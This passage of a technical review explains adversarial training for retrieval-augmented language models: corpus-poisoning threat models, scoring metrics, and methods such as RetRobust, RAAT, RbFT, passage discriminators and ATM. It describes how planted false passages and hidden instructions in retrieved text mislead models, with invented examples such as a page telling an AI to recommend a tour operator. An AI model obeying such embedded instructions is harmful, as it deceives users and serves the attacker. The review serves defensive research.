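# Adversarial training for retrieval-augmented language models: what it gains, what it costs and why it gives no worst-case guarantee

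## What does adversarial training mean for a model that reads retrieved documents?

A retrieval-augmented language model answers questions using documents fetched when the question is asked, usually from a large collection such as Wikipedia, a company's files or the open web. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, described the design as combining two memories. Parametric memory is whatever the model stored in its weights during training. Non-parametric memory is a searchable body of text outside the model, which its owner can update without any retraining. The combination helps with recent or specialised facts, but the answer depends on text that perhaps nobody has checked. A wrong document can produce a wrong answer, whether it was added by mistake or deliberately.

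Adversarial training is one attempt to make models more robust to such documents. It means training a model on inputs chosen because the model currently does badly on them. Researchers developed it in the 2010s for image classifiers, using pictures with slightly altered pixels. For a retrieval-augmented model, they change the retrieved documents instead.

### One question, start to finish

As an invented example, suppose the question is "In what year did the Harwick Bridge open?", the true answer is 1931, and the collection holds a million passages.

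The retriever, the component that scores documents against a question, converts every passage in advance into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. It converts each question into a vector when the question arrives. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), which describes an early system of this type, uses one encoder $E_P$ for passages and another encoder $E_Q$ for questions. The score of passage $p$ for question $q$ is the dot product $E_Q(q)\cdot E_P(p)$, and the retriever returns the $k$ passages with the highest scores.

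The generator, which is the language model itself, then receives a single prompt containing the system builder's standing instructions, the $k$ passages and the question, and writes the answer from it. Neither stage checks whether a passage is true. The score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, and a passage that makes the top $k$ enters the prompt as text like any other.

Suppose $k = 3$ and one of the three retrieved passages is a gold passage, meaning that it contains the correct answer: "The Harwick Bridge opened to traffic in 1931." If the other two passages aren't misleading, the model will very likely answer 1931.

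An irrelevant passage in one of the other slots, such as a paragraph on the Harwick ferry's passenger numbers in 1928, can be entirely true and still give the model a second year to pick from. With a different ranking, it could also take the slot that the gold passage needed. In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 with a single genuine passage, the one that scored highest for the question. These passages were factually correct but often did not contain the answer, and the models could score lower than they did with no document at all.

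A false passage ("The Harwick Bridge opened in 1947") is worse, because it contradicts the gold passage on the fact needed to answer the question. The model has to resolve the conflict, perhaps from its parametric memory, which will hold nothing about an obscure bridge. False passages can also outrank true ones. Su and colleagues give a real example, a question about the number of episodes in the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire*. The best genuine passage in the collection was a remark about audience ratings, with a similarity score of 1.216. A fabricated passage with the wrong number scored 1.406 because its writer had tailored it to the question.

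A hidden instruction replaces the user's question with another task, whereas the false passage corrupted the evidence for answering it. Suppose a web page about the bridge includes a sentence telling any AI system that processes the page to recommend a particular tour operator. If the model complies, its answer may not include a year at all. This is prompt injection, in which retrieved text contains hidden instructions that the model may obey as if its user had given them. Greshake (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, called the attack "indirect" because the attacker never types anything into the system, and attributed it to a blurred distinction between data and instructions. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) makes that distinction explicit. The prompt is trusted because the system's builder wrote it, and the data is untrusted because it comes from outside.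 In the paper's example, an employer uses a model to summarise job applications, and one application contains a line telling the model to rate the candidate as the best fit.

### Accidents and attackers

Retrieval noise means retrieved passages that are off-topic, related but unhelpful, or wrong, whether or not anyone planted them. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* that no retriever is completely accurate, so a model in use will inevitably meet some noise.

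In corpus poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the collection so that the retriever returns them and they change the answer. The name goes back to *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), where the aim was only to get planted passages among the top results. Later work added the effect on the answer. A planted passage and an honest error can be word for word the same, so the generator has no sure way to tell them apart. But accidental errors appear at a rate set by the collection and the retriever, so a tester can estimate the damage by sampling, while an attacker searches for a passage on which the system fails. A model that withstands 95 of 100 randomly drawn bad passages copes well with accidental errors, but it may not stop an attacker who can find one of the other five.

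A claim that a model is robust to an attacker therefore needs a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. For corpus poisoning, the threat model has to specify at least four things.

An attacker must first be able to write to the document collection. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists plausible routes: editing Wikipedia, publishing web pages that the collection will later take in, or, for a company's private files, relying on an insider. *ToxicRAG* (2026) assumes that the attacker can add documents but not edit or delete existing ones, and leaves open whether any particular deployment would allow even that.

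The number of planted passages matters because there are few slots. When Su and colleagues held $k$ at ten and raised the number of planted passages from one to five, F1 (a measure of answer quality, defined below) fell steadily. Surrounding a single planted passage with more genuine ones barely helped, but the content of the genuine passages seems to matter a lot. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding texts that contained the correct answers to a collection cut the success rate of one attack from 62% to 11%, partly because fewer planted passages reached the top $k$.

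Attackers differ in how much they know about the retriever and the generator, and sources use the same terms for this differently. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, calls an attacker with full knowledge of the system white-box, one with minimal or no knowledge black-box, and anything in between grey-box. NIST's black-box attacker may still send queries and see the replies, whereas the attacker in Zou and colleagues' black-box setting cannot query the retriever or the generator. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the defence. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a filter for retrieved documents, distinguishes four levels of this knowledge, from not knowing that the filter exists to knowing its exact thresholds, and tests the lowest two.

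Finally, what counts as a successful attack depends on the attacker's goal. Zhang and colleagues distinguish attacks that force a chosen answer to a chosen question, attacks that make the system refuse to answer, and a variant that makes it refuse only when a question contains a certain phrase.

| | Zou and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | *ToxicRAG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write access | Add passages | Add any text, through the sources of the collection | Add documents; no deleting or editing |
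| Planted passages per question | A small number, typically five | A fixed number, set in advance | One |
| Knowledge of retriever | None, or all its parameters | None, or all its parameters | None |
| Knowledge of generator | None, and no queries | No access to its parameters | None |
| Goal | A chosen wrong answer | A chosen answer, or a refusal | A chosen wrong answer |

The attacker in Zou and colleagues' setting and in *ToxicRAG* also knows the target questions in advance. This assumption favors the attacker, since real users word the same question in many ways.

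### How the studies keep score

Exact match (EM) and F1 come from reading-comprehension research, and most people still use the definitions in *SQuAD* (2016). EM is the share of answers that are identical to a reference answer once punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" are removed. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. If a question has several reference answers, the best-matching one counts. The test score is the average over questions.

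Suppose an attacker has planted passages against four questions about the Harwick Bridge:

| Question | Reference | Attacker's target | Model's answer | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of opening | 1931 | 1947 | 1931 | 1 | 1 |
| Type | steel arch | suspension | a steel arch bridge | 0 | 0.8 |
| Designer | Ada Norling | Tom Reeve | Tom Reeve | 0 | 0 |
| River | Ondle | Tarrow | Ondle | 1 | 1 |

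For the question about the type of bridge, two of the three remaining words in the answer match, so $P$ is 2/3. Both reference words appear, so $R$ is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Over the four questions, EM is 50% and F1 is 70%. The gap between EM and F1 often comes from phrasing rather than knowledge. Human answerers in *SQuAD* reached 77.0% on EM and 86.8% on F1, and their mismatches came mostly from including or leaving out an inessential word.

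Attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal. Zou and colleagues define the goal as an answer that matches the attacker's target. By that definition the rate here is 25%, because only the designer question received the attacker's answer. Attack success rate and accuracy need not add up to 100%, since an answer can be wrong without matching the attacker's target. Under one attack in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, 27% of answers were correct, 62% were the attacker's and 11% were neither.

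Other definitions would give other numbers for the same four questions, so rates from different studies can be compared only after checking what each one counted. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) counts a success whenever at least one planted passage reaches the top $k$, whatever the model then answers. If that happened for three of the four questions, the rate would be 75%. Bin Munir and colleagues count any answer that contains the attacker's string, so "1931, not 1947" would count as a success for the attacker. Even F1 can mean different things, since Zhang and colleagues' benchmark uses the name for a retrieval score rather than for word overlap in answers.

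### The objective

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the modern form of adversarial training in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They altered images of handwritten digits by shifting each pixel a small, fixed amount in the direction that raised the classifier's error. A network trained in the ordinary way misread 89.4% of the altered images. They then trained a network of the same kind with equal weight on clean images and altered copies, computing fresh copies as the network changed, and its error on altered images dropped to 17.9%. Training with random pixel changes of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% in one version and 90.4% in another, so nearly all of the gain came from searching for harmful changes. The test images were altered by the same method used in training, so the results are little evidence of how the network would handle other methods.

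Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea into the general form that the field has used since:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, and $\delta$ a change to the pixels from a set $S$ of allowed changes. For a retrieval-augmented model the same objective reads

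$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(q,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{c\in A(q)} L(\theta,\ q,\ c,\ y)\Big]$$

In this formula, $q$ is the question, $y$ is its correct answer, and $c$ is the list of passages that the generator receives. $A(q)$ is the set of lists that the threat model allows for that question, including the unaltered one. If the attacker plants passages in the collection instead of inserting them directly into the prompt, $A(q)$ contains only lists that the retriever would then return, which excludes planted passages that rank too low. The loss $L$ is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability; Fang and colleagues use the average negative log probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the correct answer. The $\max$, known as the inner maximisation, picks the allowed list with the highest loss. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over question-answer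 pairs drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, in practice the training set. The outer $\min$ adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the average.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss on the bridge question is 0.2 with the gold passage alone, 0.3 with the ferry passage added, 1.6 with the false passage and 1.1 with the hidden instruction. If we treat "1931" as one token, a loss of 1.6 means the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 20%. The inner maximisation selects the false passage, and the weight update lowers the loss on it, say to 0.9. The next time this question comes up in training, the hidden instruction has the highest loss, so the model is trained on that instead. Ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed mixture would keep including the ferry passage, which the model already handles.

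Fang and colleagues' set $A(q)$ has four members for each question: the gold passage alone, and the gold passage with each of three types of noise. The inner maximisation is trivial with four candidates, since one can compute all four losses and take the largest, but it gets harder as the set grows.

### Passages are not pixels

The objective carries over from images to documents more easily than the assumptions behind it. A pixel's brightness is close to continuous, so an attacker, or a training procedure imitating one, can compute which way to change it and take a small step. NIST notes that gradient-based methods therefore apply directly to images. Text consists of discrete tokens, and there is no equivalent small step from a word like "opened", so the attacker or training procedure has to try substitutions or have another model write candidates. A passage of 100 tokens from a vocabulary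 of 50,000 allows about $10^{470}$ combinations, although most are gibberish.

An attacker can also make a document collection larger, whereas an attacked image keeps its size. In *ToxicRAG*, the attacker leaves every existing document intact and adds a new one, choosing all of its content.

The largest difference from adversarial training on images is that changes to documents can't be capped in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues capped the change to each pixel, and Mądry and colleagues built their set $S$ from the same kind of cap. A small enough cap limits the attacker and also keeps the label correct, because a person looking at the altered digit still sees a 3. In a document, replacing "1931" with "1947" changes one token and reverses the evidence, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and leave the evidence as it was. Studies of corpus poisoning therefore tend to limit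 the number of planted passages per question and put few limits on what those passages contain. The right answer can also become uncertain. If two passages support 1947 and one supports 1931, a careful human reader without other sources might also choose 1947. Training with 1931 as the label then teaches the model to distrust the majority of its documents, which is correct here but would be wrong in a case where the majority is right.

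Empirical robustness is performance against the attacks someone tried, whereas a certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated threat model can push performance below a stated level. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under the most damaging of twenty attacks, its worst case on those questions is 80 or lower, but the test cannot establish how much lower. A certificate of 50 for one planted passage per question guarantees at least 50 correct answers against any such attack, including those nobody has thought of. It does not cover two planted passages. NIST describes most mitigations across adversarial machine learning as empirical. Bin Munir and colleagues name one defence for retrieval-augmented models that has a certificate, RobustRAG (2024), which covers a limited number of corrupted passages. The min-max objective would give a certificate if the inner maximum were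 known to be low over the whole of $A(q)$ for each question. A training run that searches only part of the set gives an empirical result.

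## How does training on a fixed set of bad documents work, and what does it gain?

The simplest methods mostly avoid the search that the min-max objective requires at every training step. They fine-tune the model on a fixed set of bad passages, collected or written before training begins. Sampling from this set at random is ordinary fine-tuning on unusual data. A method that instead computes the model's loss on a few of the prepared passages and trains on the one with the highest loss performs a very small inner maximisation.

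### A random mixture of passages

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, observed that language models don't normally see retrieved passages in training, so it is no surprise that bad passages mislead them. They wanted a relevant passage to improve a model's answers and an irrelevant one to leave its answers no worse than with no passage at all.

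Llama-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2023, did not meet the second requirement before fine-tuning. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with short answers, its EM was 29.6% without any passage. With a random passage, EM was between 17.2% and 28.2%, depending on the worked examples in the prompt. It was lowest when every worked example included the top search result, probably because those examples led the model to rely on whatever passage it received.

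Yoran and colleagues' method, RetRobust, takes pairs of questions and correct answers and attaches one passage to each question. The passage is chosen with equal probability from three sources: the top search result, a low-ranked result (about ninth on average), or the top result for a different question. The model is trained to give the correct answer in every case. For Natural Questions, 1,000 examples were enough. For questions that take several steps to answer, a larger model (a version of GPT-3) wrote out the intermediate questions and answers, and RetRobust attached passages to each step.

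If the attached passage is about beetles and the question is about the Harwick Bridge, the model can only get the answer, 1931, from its parametric memory. Training on that example is useful if the model knows the date, but otherwise it rewards a confident guess. To limit this, Yoran and colleagues dropped single-step questions that the GPT-3 model answered wrongly. This is only a partial fix, as they acknowledge, because the model being trained may not know everything the larger model knows.

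They compared RetRobust with two simpler kinds of fine-tuning. The table gives EM on Natural Questions, as an average of three training runs:

| Fine-tuned on | No passage | Top result | Low-ranked result | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions without passages | 34.1 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 31.1 |
| Questions with top results | not tested | 46.3 | 38.2 | 31.4 |
| RetRobust's mixture | not tested | 45.7 | 37.9 | 33.8 |

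With a random passage, RetRobust scored 33.8%, so it nearly met the second requirement: the model trained and tested without passages scored 34.1%. But the mixture helped much only with random passages. Over three sets of questions, it beat training on top results by an average of 3.2 points when the test passage was random, 0.4 points when it was low-ranked and 0.2 points when it was the top result. A working retriever's mistakes look more like low-ranked results than random passages, so the practical benefit of mixing is probably closer to the smaller figures.

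With the top search result, the fine-tuned 13B model also outperformed the larger Llama-2-70B without fine-tuning, which reached 42.4% at best against 45.7%. With a random passage, the larger model's best score was slightly higher (35.2% against 33.8%), presumably because it can answer more questions from memory.

Filtering the retrieved passages is an alternative that needs no fine-tuning. Yoran and colleagues used a small separate model to check whether the passage supported the answer, and fell back on an answer without retrieval if it didn't. The filter protected well against random passages but threw away many useful ones. On 2WikiMQA, a set of multi-step questions, it cut F1 with top search results from 56.0% to 39.9%, while RetRobust scored 66.9%.

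Yoran and colleagues trained on two sets of multi-step questions and tested on two other sets, and the robustness clearly carried over to only one of them. On Bamboogle, which has 120 questions, RetRobust's F1 with random passages was 43.6%, compared with 38.4% for training on top results and 29.8% for training without passages. On Fermi, a set of estimation problems, the three kinds of training gave similar scores, and training without passages scored slightly higher than the others when the test passage was the top result.

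Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, studied how much noise the training data should contain. They used five open models and five question sets, and took distracting passages from the top ten search results, which makes them harder to dismiss than random ones. Fine-tuning on gold passages alone tended to make models worse at ignoring distracting passages. Adding distracting passages to the training data fixed this without making the models worse at using gold passages. When half of the training passages were distracting, models given a distracting passage often did as well as models without retrieval. The exceptions were multi-step questions and questions that depended on an earlier conversation.

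In both studies the bad passages were unhelpful. Neither study trained on passages written to be false.

### Three kinds of noise

Fang and colleagues added false passages, and replaced the random draw with a choice of the worst case. Their method is called RAAT, for retrieval-augmented adaptive adversarial training. It distinguishes three kinds of retrieval noise:

- Irrelevant noise has nothing to do with the question. Fang and colleagues took a passage that the retriever had returned for a different question.
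- Relevant noise resembles the question but doesn't contain the answer. They took the best match among the ten retrieved passages that lacked it.
- Counterfactual noise is on topic and wrong. They took a gold passage and replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, which Fang and colleagues had ChatGPT supply.

For the Harwick Bridge question, a passage about beetles would be irrelevant noise, and "The Harwick Bridge opened in 1947" would be counterfactual noise. The paragraph on the Harwick ferry doesn't help answer the question, but it would count as relevant noise because the retriever returned it for this question.

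Fang and colleagues first measured the effect of each kind of noise on six models without fine-tuning, always placing the noise next to a gold passage. The drop in EM ranged from 0.2 points, for ChatGPT with an irrelevant passage, to 13.43 points, for Llama-2-7B with a counterfactual one.

### One update, worked through

For each training question, RAAT computes the loss on four versions, one with the gold passage alone and three with noise added. Suppose the losses for the bridge question are 0.4 with the gold passage alone, 0.5 with irrelevant noise, 0.9 with relevant noise and 1.1 with counterfactual noise.

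The training loss for adaptive adversarial training combines the highest of the four losses with a penalty on the gap between the highest and the lowest:

$$L_{\text{ada}} = L_{\max} + w_{\text{reg}}\,(L_{\max} - L_{\min})^2$$

Fang and colleagues set $w_{\text{reg}}$ to 0.1. The highest loss here is 1.1 and the lowest is 0.4, so the gap is 0.7 and its square is 0.49. The penalty is therefore 0.049, and $L_{\text{ada}}$ is 1.149.

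RAAT also trains the model on an auxiliary task, which is to recognise the kind of noise in front of it. A small added layer reads the model's internal state and predicts which of the four versions the model has received. The error of that prediction is the classification loss $L_{\text{cls}}$. Suppose it is 0.6. The total is

$$L_{\text{RAAT}} = w_{\text{ada}}\,L_{\text{ada}} + w_{\text{cls}}\,L_{\text{cls}} = 2 \times 1.149 + 1 \times 0.6 = 2.898$$

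and the update changes the weights in the direction that lowers this number.

The two middle losses, 0.5 and 0.9, don't appear in the total, so the versions with irrelevant and relevant noise affect this update only through the classification task.

The gap penalty is meant to stop the model from specialising in one kind of noise, but it also falls when the model gets worse on the easiest version, because this narrows the gap. With the numbers above, lowering the highest loss by a small amount $\varepsilon$ reduces the total by about $2.28\varepsilon$, while raising the lowest loss by the same amount reduces it by about $0.28\varepsilon$. The side effect is small at this weight, about an eighth of the intended effect, but it grows with the gap and with $w_{\text{reg}}$.

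Fang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for two passes over 4,500 questions, a total of 9,000 updates. RAAT mostly selected the versions with relevant or counterfactual noise, the kinds that had hurt performance most before fine-tuning.

### How much of the gain is adversarial?

To test the method, Fang and colleagues built a benchmark called RAG-Bench, with 1,000 factual test questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQ. The models are all versions of Llama-2-7B. Each model answers every question four times, once with the gold passage alone and once with each of the three kinds of noise added. The averages in the table below are over these four conditions.

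| Fine-tuning | F1, gold passage alone | F1, counterfactual noise added | Average F1 | Average EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.56 | 51.81 | 56.68 | 43.19 |
| Gold passages only | 80.31 | 73.08 | 76.50 | 69.62 |
| RetRobust | 80.10 | 75.46 | 77.41 | 70.88 |
| All four versions, no selection | 85.47 | 83.25 | 84.27 | 79.73 |
| RAAT | 87.15 | 86.29 | 86.35 | 82.23 |

RAAT's average F1 is 29.7 points above that of the model without fine-tuning, but 19.8 of those points come from fine-tuning on gold passages alone, which is not adversarial training. Much of this part of the gain probably comes from the model learning to give short answers in the expected form, since its EM when given only the gold passage rises from 51.80% to 74.03%. Training on all four versions of every question adds 7.8 points. RAAT's selection of the worst version, its gap penalty and its classification task together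 add the last 2.1 points of F1, and raise EM by 2.5 points.

Some of the 7.8-point improvement may come simply from more training rather than from resistance to noise. The model trained on all four versions sees four examples for each question, whereas the model trained on gold passages sees one. Training on all four versions also raises F1 by 5.2 points in the condition without noise. The drop in F1 when counterfactual noise is added is a cleaner measure of robustness. It is 13.8 points without fine-tuning, 7.2 after training on gold passages, 2.2 after training on all four versions and 0.9 with RAAT. On this measure too, most of RAAT's advantage over training on gold passages comes from varied data.

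RetRobust does only slightly better than training on gold passages, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. RetRobust never trains on false passages, while RAAT and the model trained on all four versions train on the same kind of false passage used in the test. Even so, adding counterfactual noise lowered RetRobust's score by 4.6 points rather than 7.2, so training on unhelpful passages seems to give some protection against false ones.

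When Fang and colleagues removed the classification task from RAAT, the average fell by 0.49 points of F1 and 0.52 of EM. When they removed the gap penalty instead, it fell by 0.72 and 0.66. Nearly all of the loss from removing the penalty came with irrelevant noise, where F1 fell from 86.80% to 83.92%, while the score with counterfactual noise rose slightly. This fits the penalty's purpose, which is to keep the model from improving on the hardest kind of noise at the expense of an easy one.

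They didn't try keeping the penalty and the classification task while replacing the selection of the worst version with a random choice. The contribution of the selection, the part that makes the method adversarial, is therefore unknown. If the separate effects added up, the selection would account for only about 0.9 points of F1 and 1.3 of EM. With 3,000 test questions, sampling error alone is about 0.7 points for a single EM score near 82%. Comparing models on the same questions is more precise, but a difference of half a point between two training runs is still weak evidence.

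### What RAG-Bench leaves out

Every RAG-Bench test includes a gold passage and at most one bad passage, so the right answer is always in the text and the model has to pick it out. RAG-Bench doesn't include cases where the retriever has missed the answer or where false passages outnumber true ones, although Zou and colleagues' attacker typically plants five false passages per question. RetRobust and RAAT train different skills. A RetRobust example with a random passage makes the model fall back on memory, whereas every RAAT example can be solved by reading the gold passage.

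The questions are also easier than average for retrieval. Fang and colleagues used only questions for which the retriever's ten results included at least two gold passages, because they needed one to keep and one to falsify. This excluded about half of the Natural Questions test set (leaving 1,833 of 3,610 questions) and a similar share of WebQ.

A more serious limit is that the test noise was built the same way as the training noise. The questions differ, but in both cases a counterfactual passage is a real Wikipedia passage with the answer swapped. A model can do well on the test by learning to notice swapped answers, which may be no use against a passage someone has written from scratch. The inner maximisation doesn't help, because it only chooses among the four prepared versions.

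### Training a model to spot false passages

A model can also be trained explicitly to notice swapped answers. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, trained a question-answering model together with a discriminator, a small classifier that predicts whether someone has altered each passage. The underlying model, FiD, encodes each passage separately with the question, and then a decoder reads all the encodings and writes the answer. The discriminator is a single layer that works on those encodings. The joint training is meant to make the encodings indicate when a passage is suspect, so that the decoder can use that information.

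The training loss has three parts. The first is the usual loss on the correct answer, and the second is the discriminator's error on each passage. The third contrasts altered with original passages for the same question, so that the discriminator can't score well by labelling every passage original. Without a discriminator, EM on a small development set averaged 38.2% over three levels of false passages. It averaged 43.0% with the first two parts of the loss and 44.3% with all three.

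On the full Natural Questions test set, Hong and colleagues replaced the correct answer in a controlled share of the five retrieved passages:

| Share of passages altered | EM without discriminator | EM with discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.2 |
| 15% | 47.7 | 51.8 |
| 25% | 40.0 | 45.6 |
| 35% | 30.6 | 36.4 |

The discriminator barely lowers the model's score when all the passages are genuine, and it recovers four to six points when some are false. But with 35% of passages altered, the model still scores 27 points lower than it does on clean passages.

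Part of the reason is that the discriminator misses many false passages. When a quarter of the passages were false, it flagged only 65% of the false ones, though 96% of the passages it flagged were false. Hong and colleagues also added the discriminator's predictions to GPT-3.5's prompt. With 35% of passages altered, this raised GPT-3.5's EM from 24.2% to 28.6%. GPT-3.5 scored 36.8% without any documents, so retrieval still lowered its score even with the predictions.

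Swapping names is a crude way to make a false passage, because it can leave inconsistencies in the text. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the altered passage changes the name of the founder of Victoria's Secret, but his wife still has the original founder's surname. They found mismatches of this kind in 27.5% of a sample of swapped passages. A discriminator could learn to detect these mismatches without learning to check the facts. The counterfactual noise in RAAT may have the same problem.

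They therefore made a second set of false passages by having GPT-3.5 rewrite genuine passages for training and GPT-4 do the same for testing. With these passages, the discriminator improved FiD's average EM by 1.3 points on Natural Questions and 5.6 points on TriviaQA. Each test used 256 questions, so the gain on Natural Questions is about three questions per condition and could easily be chance. The discriminator needed both swapped and rewritten passages in its training data to handle both kinds.

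Hong and colleagues also tried the idea without training, by instructing GPT-3.5 to identify the altered passages before answering. This made little difference to its scores when names had been swapped. In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) tested the prompted version against planted passages, using a newer Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the attacker's target. With one planted passage among five, the instruction lowered the attack success rate from 41% to 38% on Natural Questions and from 47% to 40% on TriviaQA. They didn't test the trained discriminator, so its value against deliberate poisoning is still unknown.

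### When every passage is bad

Tu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RbFT*, dropped the assumption that a gold passage is always present. Their method, robust fine-tuning, replaces each of the five retrieved passages with a bad one at a set probability, ranging from 20% to 100%. The bad passages are of the same three kinds as in RAAT but are built differently. To make the counterfactual passages, a small language model invents a plausible wrong answer and rewrites the genuine passages to match it.

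The model trains on two tasks. In the detection task, it labels every passage in the list as helpful, related but unhelpful, irrelevant, or incorrect. In the answering task, it must answer the question correctly from the damaged list. Neither task involves a search for the worst case. Tu and colleagues drew 20,000 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and the multi-step question set HotpotQA, and held back a tenth for validation.

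The table shows EM on 3,000 test questions for Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, including the versions trained on only one of the two tasks. The detection-only version also trained on ordinary question answering with the original passages, because it would otherwise have lost the ability to answer questions.

| Passages in the test | No fine-tuning | Detection only | Answering only | Both tasks |
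|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original results | 43.8 | 49.7 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| 40% counterfactual | 32.8 | 41.3 | 39.9 | 44.2 |
| All related but unhelpful | 16.9 | 28.4 | 28.9 | 31.1 |
| All irrelevant | 7.1 | 24.3 | 25.4 | 28.2 |
| All counterfactual | 9.0 | 22.7 | 30.3 | 33.8 |

These gains are large, but the percentages that Tu and colleagues emphasise are relative. With all passages counterfactual, their method scored 33.8% and the next-best method, AstuteRAG, scored 19.6%, so the reported 72.4% improvement is a difference of 14.2 points. AstuteRAG needs no fine-tuning, but it takes several extra rounds of generation to compare the model's own knowledge with the documents when a question arrives. Results were similar for a second model, Qwen2.5-3B, whose EM with all passages counterfactual rose from 8.9% to 25.1%.

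Training the model to answer from damaged lists slightly lowered its score on the original results, from 43.8% to 42.7%. Adding the detection task reversed that drop and improved the score in every other condition. The similar classification task in RAAT added only half a point. This may be because RAAT always supplies a gold passage, so its model can often answer correctly without identifying what is wrong with the other passage.

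Shen and colleagues argued that an explicit judgement of relevance can be unnecessary, but they were mainly objecting to an extra step when the model answers a question, which adds delay and mistakes of its own. Tu and colleagues avoid that step by using the labels only in training, and their model answers about as fast as before.

The result when every passage is counterfactual is odd. The model scores 26.5% without documents or fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it scores 33.8% with five passages that all support a wrong answer, which is also better than its score with five irrelevant passages. The false passages therefore seem to help. They are rewritten versions of the top search results, and most of their content is still true. In one of Tu and colleagues' examples, the question is which Canadian city housed the headquarters of the group that took over the silverware maker Roden Brothers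 in 1953. The passages give the city as Toronto but also include the buyer's name, Henry Birks and Sons, which may be enough for a model to recall Montreal. The small rewriting model may also have left in some mentions of the correct answer. An attacker writing a passage from scratch has no reason to include such hints.

As on RAG-Bench, some of the improvement probably comes from fine-tuning itself. Tu and colleagues don't report results for a model fine-tuned only on ordinary question answering, so we can't tell how much. Their test passages also come from the same three procedures, with the same replacement rates, as the training passages, so the scores measure how well the model answers new questions when passages are damaged in ways it saw in training.

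## What does training against a learned attacker add?

Once a model can handle the passages in a fixed set, further training on them improves it little. A second model could keep the training difficult by writing new false documents and learning which ones do the most damage. *ATM* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to retrieval-augmented models, using two language models with about seven billion parameters each. The generator, a version of Llama-2, answers questions, and the attacker, a Mistral model, writes false documents. The attacker performs the inner maximisation of the min-max objective. It can write any text, whereas RAAT could only choose among four prepared versions of each question.

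### One round of ATM

Training begins with the generator alone. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned it on questions with retrieved documents and correct answers. They added three exercises made from the same data: answering from a single document, answering without documents, and finding the document that contains the answer. The attacker has no training at this stage, only a prompt. Each adversarial round then has five steps:

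1. For every training question, the attacker reads the question and a top-ranked document, and writes several false documents on the same subject.
2. The generator reads each false document on its own, and the training program computes how improbable the correct answer has become.
3. An update to the attacker makes it more likely to write documents like the most damaging one and less likely to write documents like the least damaging one.
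4. The program adds the false documents to the retrieved ones and shuffles the list at random.
5. An update to the generator makes the correct answer more probable given the shuffled list, with a penalty if its answer probabilities differ from those it gives with the original list.

The score in step 2 is perplexity, which for a one-token answer is 1 divided by the answer's probability. (For longer answers, it is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token.) Suppose the attacker writes three false documents about the Harwick Bridge, and the generator gives "1931" a probability of 5% with the first document in its context, 20% with the second and 50% with the third. The perplexities are 20, 5 and 2. The attacker's update treats the first document as preferred and the third as rejected, and does not use the second.

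Step 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers mostly use to fit chat models to human preferences. DPO needs only pairs of better and worse outputs. In ATM the generator's perplexity replaces the human judge. The attacker's loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{A_\theta(d_w)}{A_{\text{ref}}(d_w)} - \beta \log\frac{A_\theta(d_l)}{A_{\text{ref}}(d_l)}\right)$$

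Here $d_w$ is the preferred document and $d_l$ the rejected one. $A_\theta(d)$ is the probability that the current attacker writes document $d$ for this question, and $A_{\text{ref}}(d)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original attacker. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls as the attacker becomes more likely than its original version to write the damaging document and less likely to write the harmless one. Before any update both ratios are 1, so the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. If an update doubles the first ratio and halves the second, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.626.

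The generator's loss in step 5 has two parts:

$$L_{\text{gen}} = -\sum_{t}\log P(a_t\mid a_{<t},q,D') + \alpha\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid a_{<t},q,D)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\mid a_{<t},q,D')\big)$$

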